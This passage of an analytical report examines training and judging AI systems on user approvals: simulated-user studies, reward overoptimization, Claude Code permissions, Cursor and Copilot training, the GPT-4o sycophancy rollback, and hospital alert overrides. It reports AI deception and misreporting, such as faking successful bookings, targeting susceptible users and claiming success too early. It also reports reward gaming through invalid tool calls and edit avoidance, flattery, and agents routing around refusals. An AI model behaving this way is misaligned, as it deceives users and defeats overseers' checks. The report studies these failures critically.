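Some companies want to train chatbots on their users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or down, because these cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A language model played the users and rated the conversations. Over several rounds, training made the chatbot's best-rated behaviour more likely and its worst-rated behaviour less likely. Such an experiment can show what training does if some users react in a certain way, but not how many real users react that way.

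In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot reported the error. After training, it often told them that the booking had succeeded. A log of their reactions would record satisfaction even though no tickets had been booked.

In another setting, users discussed personal problems, and some of them responded favourably when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them from details in the conversation. It encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the details didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

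An overall approval rate can't reveal this harm, because the people the chatbot harms are among those who approve. Spot checks may also miss it. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 20 conversations has about a 67% chance of including none of theirs. The chatbot scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers may have to inspect conversations from the same user population they used for training.

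They also tried two remedies:

- They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, in some runs up to 75% of it. The harmful behaviour hardly decreased, but scores on the standard tests improved, which could give a false sense of security.
- They used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped inventing successful bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

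The study's main weakness is that no real people took part, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in a second family of models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with 8 billion in the main experiments.

They also point out that paid evaluators are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about them. An agent that sends proposals to the same few engineers every day is more like the chatbot in this respect. If its instructions or records identify the reviewer, training on approvals could teach it to send its weaker proposals to whoever checks least. The team's overall approval rate would rise, and careful reviewers would see nothing wrong.

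### The curve of proxy and true reward

Tracking quality at every stage of training would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimized outputs for a proxy's score while recording both the proxy and gold scores.

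The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how far optimization had gone. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the distribution of outputs differs from the original model's. With d as the square root of this divergence, the average gain in gold score, R, closely followed these formulas:

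Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how much optimization helps at first, and β describes how quickly the harm builds up. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The example figures below use this formula with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.4.

| Outputs to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in gold score (R) |
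|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.00 |

Choosing from about 12 outputs works best here. Choosing the output with the highest proxy score out of 1,400 is no better than taking the first output, although it gives the highest proxy score in the table. With any coefficients, the best-of-n curve peaks at a distance of d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

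Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it also fit the results when they later tested it up to 60,000. Proxies with more parameters or more training data did better and allowed more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

A common safeguard is to penalize the model during training for moving away from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

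Collecting fresh judgements partway through should help more. If a team divides the same total distance into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k, under some simplifying assumptions. But the fresh judgements must be as good as the first ones. A gold model's judgements are equally good in every round by definition, but Wen and colleagues' evaluators became less accurate when they judged a trained model.

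Because the gold model stands in for the human judge, the curve measures only the gap between a reward model and the judge it learned from. If that judge approves bad work, the gold score will rise as the system produces more of it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a second gap, between the judge and what people actually want, but leave it out of their experiments. This second gap matters most for approval rates, and of the experiments here, only the human evaluations by Wen and colleagues measured it directly.

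### How much optimization the data can support

Later work found the same curve, again without human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods well when GPT-4's preferences were used as the measure of true quality, so leaving out the reward model doesn't remove the problem of overoptimization.

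Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that, under their assumptions, the gain in true quality can't exceed:

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is how much quality varies between outputs, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible outputs that are relevant to a particular request. While K is the smaller of the two terms, more optimization can help. Once K exceeds the other term, only more data can raise the limit, and it does so very slowly. If p is 1%, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit from about 2.3σ to 4.2σ.

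Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction that the best gold score grows with the square root of log M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. For each amount of data M, they found the best gold score that optimization could reach. The predicted pattern explained between 95% and 99% of the variation and fitted clearly better than growth in proportion to M or its square root. Plain log M fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when the preference labels contained random errors.

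The theory assumes that quality follows a normal distribution and that the labels, even when noisy, tend to favour the better output. Both assumptions are doubtful for human approvals. Still, the limit holds no matter how a team uses its data, which is a reason to match the amount of training to the number of judgements available. A few hundred approvals from one engineer justify less optimization than hundreds of thousands of careful comparisons.

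### Why true reward can turn downward

The simplest explanation for the rise and fall comes from much smaller systems. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied simulated worlds such as grids in which an agent moves from square to square. They could calculate the true reward exactly in these worlds, without a human or model as judge.

An agent's behaviour can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. All possible behaviours, plotted as points, form a shape with flat sides. Each reward corresponds to a direction in which behaviour improves according to that reward, and the angle between two rewards' directions measures how much they disagree.

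A walker in a walled field tries to get as far east as possible, as a proxy for a true goal that lies 60 degrees north of east. Each metre east brings half a metre of progress towards the true goal, so the proxy works well at first. Then the walker reaches a wall that runs 40 degrees south of east. Each metre along the wall still gains 0.77 metres of easting, but now loses 0.17 metres of progress towards the true goal. The proxy and the goal are unchanged, but the walker can no longer improve both by walking east.

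Optimizing a proxy reward doesn't always make the true reward decline. Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of environment, proxy and amount of optimization. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. They created each proxy by mixing the true reward with an unrelated random one, so the 19.3% depends on that choice and doesn't estimate how often training on human approval goes wrong.

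The same geometry tells a developer when to stop. Let θ be the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward. After each step of training, divide the increase in proxy reward by the distance that behaviour has moved, and stop before the first step for which:

increase in proxy reward / distance moved < sin(θ) × size of the proxy reward

The size of the proxy reward is its steepest possible increase per unit of distance, which is 1 for the walker. The sine of 60 degrees is 0.87. The walker may continue east, which gains 1 metre of easting per metre walked, but should stop at the wall, because following it gains only 0.77, which is less than 0.87.

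In the experiments, this rule prevented every decline in true reward, but the average loss of available reward ranged from 10% to 44% across worlds. The rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, whether or not the actual one would. If the wall had run 40 degrees north of east, following it would also have gained 0.77 metres of easting per metre. The rule would still have stopped the walk, even though continuing would have brought the walker closer to the true goal.

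The stopping rule's guarantee fails if the true angle θ is larger than the developer assumed, and in the worst case the decline is as bad as it would be without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward. For an agent trained on approvals, those experts would need more time and information than the reviewers whose approvals were used as the proxy.

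## Usage records and incident reports from AI products

Companies that run AI products record far more human decisions than any experiment does, but they seldom know which were right. They usually have only their users' clicks, and sometimes a record of what happened next, without the known answers that laboratory researchers could compare approvals with.

### Two approval rates from Claude Code

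In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97%. If both figures measure the same thing, rejections fell by more than half in five months, from 7% of prompts to 3%. But Anthropic didn't explain in either post which users, dates or kinds of prompt the figure covers, or how it averaged the answers.

The difference could come entirely from how the rates were averaged. Suppose half of the users see 100 prompts a month and approve 88% of them, while the other half see 900 and approve 98%. The average user's approval rate is then 93%, but the approval rate across all prompts is 97% because the heavier users answer 90% of them. Unless the definitions match, the two figures are not evidence that users became less careful or that the agent improved.

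Neither figure measures how many requests people read, since both careful and careless users approve the safe ones. To measure attention, someone has to determine independently which requests were bad, or plant a bad one, as in the experiment with 1,053 testers.

Anthropic takes the 39% rejection rate for plans as a sign that people scrutinize plans more. The rate does show that users don't simply approve whatever appears on the screen, but people also reject sound plans when they think of a better idea.

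Even a rejection is hard to interpret, because it may not stop the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a user refuses a request. A user might stop an agent from opening a file of passwords, then approve a script without noticing that it reads the same file. The log would show one rejection and one approval, even though the agent got the access the user had refused. The study also warns against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, since they may come from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work.

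### Permissions that stop the questions

Many Claude Code users have written allow-rules, which let the agent run every command of a certain form without asking for approval. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. The company adds that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that runs a programming language such as Python. Anthropic considers these two permissions practically equivalent, because an agent can write a Python program that deletes files.

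It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they cover all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule has in effect allowed everything. If they cover only the rule-writers, about 24% of active users have done so. Either way, Anthropic reports growth of roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

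Clicking "don't ask again" sets the threshold for autonomy at one approval, after which the agent can take similar actions indefinitely without asking. According to Anthropic's March post, the company's automatic classifier has also sometimes mistaken approval of one action for consent to a similar one.

These allow-rules also affect the approval rate in the same way as a gate that lets routine actions skip review. If people write them for the commands they always approve, the rate will fall as the rules spread, even if users and the agent behave exactly as before.

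Future figures will be harder still to compare with the 97%. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode the classifier decides, but Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Most people who answer prompts will then be those who chose to keep manual review or whose agent has just been blocked repeatedly. Both groups may well reject more than 3%, so a higher rejection rate wouldn't mean that the agent had got worse.

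Incident reports can reveal some of what approval logs leave out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give users enough information to judge the request (some reports involved both problems). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code that file contains. A log of human decisions would omit the automatic approvals and record the uninformed ones as ordinary acceptances.

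Since the study started from reports of damage, it can't establish how risky automatic approval is. Measuring that risk would require knowing how many sessions with automatic approval ended well, and people rarely report those.

### How supervision changes with experience

People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that newer users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work that begin with a user's message), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

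Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch the agent, intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and interruptions are better evidence of attention than approvals because people rarely interrupt out of habit. A team that looked only at approvals would conclude that supervision had disappeared when some of it had shifted to watching and interrupting.

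Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than the quality of its work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched it no more closely.

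Another weakness of the comparison is that the people with 750 sessions are those who kept using the product. Those who found it unreliable may have left after 20 sessions, so some of the increase in automatic approval could come from their departure rather than from individuals becoming more trusting.

Anthropic has somewhat better evidence about its own staff. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so the drop is more likely due to a better agent than to less attentive engineers. However, Claude itself judged whether each session had succeeded.

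### Records with a second measurement

Outside researchers have begun to collect similar records. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to make their logs public. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Developers interrupted the agent or objected to its work in about half of all turns.

This figure and the 97% approval rate describe different groups of people, but both could be true of the same developer. Someone might approve ten commands in a row and then complain about the resulting program, because each permission prompt covers a single step and many objections are about the result.

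Baumann and colleagues also measured how much of an agent's code people kept. Developers committed 65.0% of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code (often called vibe coding), and 55.9% when they wrote the code together with it. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure could reflect either better code or less scrutiny.

Baumann and colleagues included an independent check that most such records lack. They ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for known security weaknesses, on each project before and after every change. Per line committed, vibe coding introduced security weaknesses at about 3.2 times the rate of collaborative coding, yet people kept a larger share of the vibe-coded code. This doesn't establish that reduced scrutiny caused the additional weaknesses, since people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of program, and a scanner both misses real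 flaws and flags harmless code. But a team that measured quality by the share of code kept would have preferred vibe coding despite its additional security problems.

Complaints have the same limitation as approvals, because users can only object to what they notice. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions, some from SWE-chat, for moments when a developer pushed back against an agent. They excluded cases where a developer silently discarded the work or fixed it by hand, which a chat log doesn't show. The overall rate of visible failures declined over time. The obvious explanation is that agents improved, but the rate would also fall if developers checked the agents' work less.

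In 22.6% of the failures that Tang and colleagues found, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by claiming success too early. The share of such failures grew over time. A count based on developers' objections is particularly likely to miss them, because a developer who believes the agent's report has no reason to object.

Anthropic compared harm under manual approval and auto mode in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the severity of any harm and judged whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

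This measure is more informative than an approval rate because it includes harmful actions that got through manual review. But the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems caught every serious case but flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be equally common in both modes. Auto mode would look safer only because a larger share of its flagged sessions were false alarms. Users also chose their own mode, so the work may have differed between modes.

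Automatic approval systems also need an independent check of whether their decisions were correct. Anthropic's post reports that the classifier had blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May. It presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But in an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. So the blocks at Gusto could all have been correct or all have been mistakes.

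### Training on the Tab key

In Claude Code, approvals mostly control what a single user's agent may do. The company behind the code editor Cursor uses acceptances to retrain a model for all its users. The model powers Cursor's Tab feature, which predicts a programmer's next edit and may suggest it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) describes how the company trains it.

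Cursor uses reinforcement learning with a reward based directly on acceptance. In a simplified version of that reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The result is positive only when p is above 25%. The model should show a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, because its average reward is 0.15. If the chance is only 10%, the average reward is -0.15 and the model should show nothing. In general, if acceptance adds a to the reward and rejection subtracts b, the model should make a suggestion when p exceeds b/(a + b). This threshold depends only on the ratio of a to b, which is 3 to 1 here. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility of moving to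 another place in the code to suggest more edits.

Cursor's reward is better designed than the accept rate alone would be. A model trained only to maximize its accept rate could show one very safe suggestion a day and nothing else. Under Cursor's reward, a suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted is worth making even if it lowers the accept rate.

Cursor's training method works only on suggestions from the model being trained, so for each round Cursor releases a new version to users and collects their responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At that speed, acceptances can change the model many times before anyone has had time to evaluate its effect on people's work.

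### Twenty-one percent fewer, twenty-eight percent more

Cursor reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an accept rate 28% higher. If both percentages are relative to the old model and programmers send the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions rises by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

Most of the change comes from fewer rejections. Jain doesn't publish the underlying accept rate, but suppose it was 30%. Out of 1,000 suggestions from the old model, programmers would have accepted 300 and rejected 700. They would see 790 from the new model, accept about 303 and reject about 487. Under the simplified reward, the total would rise from 50 to about 106.

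On a favourable interpretation, Cursor has removed about 30% of the distractions with no downside. Jain argues that too many incorrect suggestions disrupt a programmer's concentration, and that sometimes no model could predict what the programmer will do next, so it should make no suggestion. Programmers who have had to dismiss a wrong guess every few seconds will find this convincing.

But the model may also be hiding useful suggestions. Suppose there are 100 possible suggestions that each have a 20% chance of acceptance. The model should hide them all, so programmers avoid about 80 suggestions they would have rejected but miss about 20 they would have accepted. Whether this helps programmers overall depends on whether those 20 would have saved a few keystrokes or half an hour. The 1% net gain in accepted suggestions doesn't settle the question, because the new model could have lost many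 valuable ones and gained a slightly larger number of trivial ones.

Cursor's logs don't directly show whether programmers would have accepted a suggestion that never appeared. The company says it tries to keep the accept rate high, and it trains the model with a reward based on acceptance. A higher accept rate is therefore mainly evidence that the training worked as intended. Independent evidence of a benefit would have to come from another measure, such as how quickly programmers finish their work.

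GitHub has published the same pair of figures for three 2025 releases of a similar feature in its Copilot assistant, each compared with the version in use at the time. The last column uses the same calculation, which assumes that GitHub's acceptance rate is also the share of displayed suggestions that people accept.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
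|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Ranking GitHub's releases by their gain in acceptance rate gives exactly the reverse of the order by gain in accepted suggestions. The November release had the largest rise in acceptance rate and the only fall in accepted suggestions, while the April release had the smallest rise in the rate and by far the largest increase in accepted suggestions.

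Developers disagree about how many suggestions they want. GitHub reduced the number in May because developers had complained that there were too many. People also hid suggestions less often after each of the three releases, which suggests that they found them less annoying. But other developers asked for a more assertive assistant, and GitHub concludes that there is no universal preference, so an average acceptance rate combines groups that want different things.

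According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimized Copilot's code completion for the highest possible acceptance rate. It later realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, such as a closing bracket, which nearly everyone would accept even though it would help hardly anyone. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters remain in the code, which excludes suggestions that people accept and then delete.

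Problems persisted when GitHub trained a newer version on rewards for quality, relevance and helpfulness. An early iteration of it wrote completions that were too long and full of unnecessary comments, so GitHub added a penalty for them.

### When doing nothing costs nothing

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version as often as every five hours. It also describes two ways Composer had exploited the reward.

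Composer works by issuing tool calls, which are instructions to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, presumably because it looked like useless data. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If success scores 1 point, failure scores −1, and a task has a 30% chance of success, a real attempt scores −0.4 on average, while an invalid call brings no penalty. Training made failed attempts less likely but did not discourage invalid calls, so invalid calls gradually replaced them. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

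The other problem was harder to notice because the behaviour is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and the reward didn't penalise it for code it didn't write. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A good programmer also asks questions when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward asking never became worse than editing. Jackson and colleagues write that without intervention, the rate of edits falls precipitously. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stop it.

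Both problems arose because a model could get zero reward instead of risking a negative one. Cursor had created this option on purpose in the Tab model, because an editor that interrupts less is often better, but a user who has asked Composer to fix a bug wants it fixed.

An approval rate for edits would probably have made the second problem look like an improvement. Suppose Composer makes 100 edits, 60 easy and 40 risky, and users accept 95% of the easy edits and 60% of the risky ones. The overall approval rate is 81%. If Composer replaces all the risky edits with questions, the rate rises to 95%, even though Composer does less work. Cursor caught the problem because it also tracked how often Composer made any edits.

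Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but Composer's questions are a reason for caution. The frequency of questions doesn't show whether an agent asks because it needs to or because asking is safe. There is no evidence that Claude's questions come from a faulty reward, though Anthropic warns that some may be unnecessary or badly timed.

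### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking riskier but also harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the test shows that the score is wrong. Real users want their work done and will complain or leave if it isn't, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it by definition produces a better model.

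The last step is true but doesn't help much, because the question is whether the reward captures what users want. It clearly didn't in either of Cursor's examples. Jackson and colleagues also credit monitoring with exposing the decline in edits and don't mention user complaints, so someone at Cursor had to be looking at the right graph to notice the decline.

The argument is strongest for failures that users can see. People quickly notice when an agent issues a broken command or answers every request with a question. Few would notice a program that silently omits some customers, or a security flaw that nobody exploits for a year. In the laboratory studies of approval training, faulty programs became harder for people to recognize as faulty, and people who missed the faults would not have reported them.

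Cursor's results for an improved version of Composer are modest but use better measures than a click. Agent edits that remained in the code increased by 2.28% from the previous version, and dissatisfied follow-up messages decreased by 3.13%. An edit that remains has had some time to cause trouble, but it may also remain because nobody has looked at it again. Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error for these small changes. They do test each version on a separate set of programming tasks before releasing it, a check that doesn't depend on users' reactions.

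### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind involved GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. An update that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025 made the model flatter users excessively, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI had decided that the update was a mistake, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

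OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the April update's release, describes how user approval influenced the update at two stages. During training, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

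An invented example shows how adding a reasonable signal can lead a system to favour flattery. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the combined score, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though the candid answer still scores higher on the main signal.

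User approval then influenced OpenAI's decision to release the new model. The company tried it on a small number of users and compared measures such as thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. The users seemed to like it. Automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

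The user test was a poor check on the training because both relied on similar judgements. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings will make the model more flattering, and the model will then score well in a test based on their ratings. The favourable result confirmed that the model had become better at pleasing users. Of the evidence OpenAI describes, only the testers' doubts pointed to the problem, and the company gave them less weight because they were subjective.

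For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to continue the conversation and praise the user. Before the release, employees created a channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

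### How much did the thumbs data contribute?

OpenAI does not blame the ratings alone. The update also changed the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more simply that staff found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Both accounts could be right if the ratings were the largest of several causes. The only direct way to find out would be to compare versions trained with and without each change, and OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

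The ratings seem less likely to be the whole explanation because the version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic. The company kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors. The thumbs signal was introduced in April, so it can't explain the March version's flattery, although OpenAI may have used ratings in other ways before.

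The release decision is easier to assess than the training. OpenAI and the employees both say that favourable user data outweighed a correct warning. This is true whichever change made the model flattering.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if people came to dislike flattery over time. But HH also did well on daily return visits, a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, so measuring approval over a longer period would not necessarily have prevented the release. In its later post, OpenAI made a more relevant promise to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

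The episode partly supports Cursor's argument that real users expose cheating. Within two days, users complained loudly about a problem that the company's evaluations had missed. But the people who complained about HH were reacting to flattery they recognized. The March version had drawn no comparable reaction, and it became the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

A user test can also miss harm to a small group, as in the experiments with simulated users. After releasing a newer model, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users in a sample showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 users would include only about seven such people. The estimate doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused the symptoms.

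## Operator overrides in hospitals and self-driving cars

Hospitals and road regulators were counting people's interventions in automated systems long before coding agents existed. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's record and may display an alert, such as a warning that the new drug interacts with one the patient already takes. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. An alert is in effect a proposal to reconsider, so the override rate is a rejection rate. Researchers have also reviewed patients' charts to judge whether individual overrides were right, which companies seldom do for clicks in an AI product.

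### How often doctors override alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found average override rates ranging from 46.2% to 96.2%. At a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023).

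According to Anthropic's two published figures, users of Claude Code reject only 3% to 7% of its permission prompts, but these rates aren't comparable with the rates at which doctors override medication alerts. Someone who clicks without reading, just to continue working, will approve an agent's command but override an alert. Inattention therefore lowers the rejection rate for commands and raises the override rate for alerts.

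A doctor who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. In Medina, the most common reasons doctors gave for overrides were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they all did so, about 63% of the alerts had some effect, although doctors accepted only 8%. But a doctor in a hurry could give a standard reason without meaning to act on it, so somebody has to check whether the blood test or dose change happened.

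### What experts found in the charts

The studies in Poly and colleagues' review set criteria for judging overrides of each type of alert, based on guidelines and clinical experience. Pharmacists, physicians or nurses then checked the doctor's stated reason against the patient's chart. For example, an alert may warn that a patient's kidneys are working too poorly for metformin, a diabetes drug. The experts might consider the override appropriate if the kidney reading had dropped below the drug's threshold only temporarily.

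Experts within a study usually agreed with each other, with agreement scores between 0.79 and 0.97. On the same scale, the people who labelled agent actions in *Oversight Has a Capacity* scored 0.52.

Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatient prescribing shows that an override rate reveals little. The first two columns of figures below come from Poly and colleagues. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that experts considered inappropriate, assuming that the overrides they examined were typical.

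| Type of alert | Override rate | Appropriate overrides | Inappropriate overrides, as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred drug available | 85% | 57% | 37% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |

Doctors overrode kidney and allergy alerts almost equally often, but experts agreed with 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney overrides. Doctors often override an allergy alert because the patient has already taken the drug without a reaction. A hospital that looked only at override rates could not tell that its doctors were handling allergy alerts well but overriding kidney alerts they should have followed.

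### Poor alerts, good judgement or inattention

Sometimes the alerts themselves are poor. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that only 28 (7.3%) of 382 alerts about 20 drugs were clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, expecting those alerts to be less relevant, so the figure doesn't describe all the alerts in that system.

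Of the 182 alerts in the sample that doctors had not overridden, at least 154 (85%) were irrelevant, because only 28 alerts in the whole sample were relevant. A low override rate is therefore weak evidence that alerts are good, since doctors can also accept irrelevant ones.

Frequent overriding can also reflect sound clinical judgement. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care, all by the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Experts still judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 could have harmed patients, as 28.5% of them increased the risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure and 16.5% the risk of damage to the heart.

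The evidence for inattention is strongest for kidney alerts. Over three years, prescribers overrode 78.2% of the 4,120 kidney alerts in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. Experts examined 289 of the overrides and considered only 29.4% appropriate. If these were typical, inappropriate overrides made up about 55% of all kidney alerts. Prescribers accepted another 22%, so even if every accepted alert was sound, they overrode at least 72% of the sound ones. (This study and the primary-care study are both in Poly and colleagues' review, so they add detail to it rather than independent support.)

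A doctor can read a warning carefully and still misjudge it, so inappropriate overrides don't prove that prescribers weren't reading. Prescribers who received more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while those who received fewer overrode an average of 70%. Repetition may have made them less attentive, as in the experiments on habituation, but doctors who see many kidney alerts probably have different patients too.

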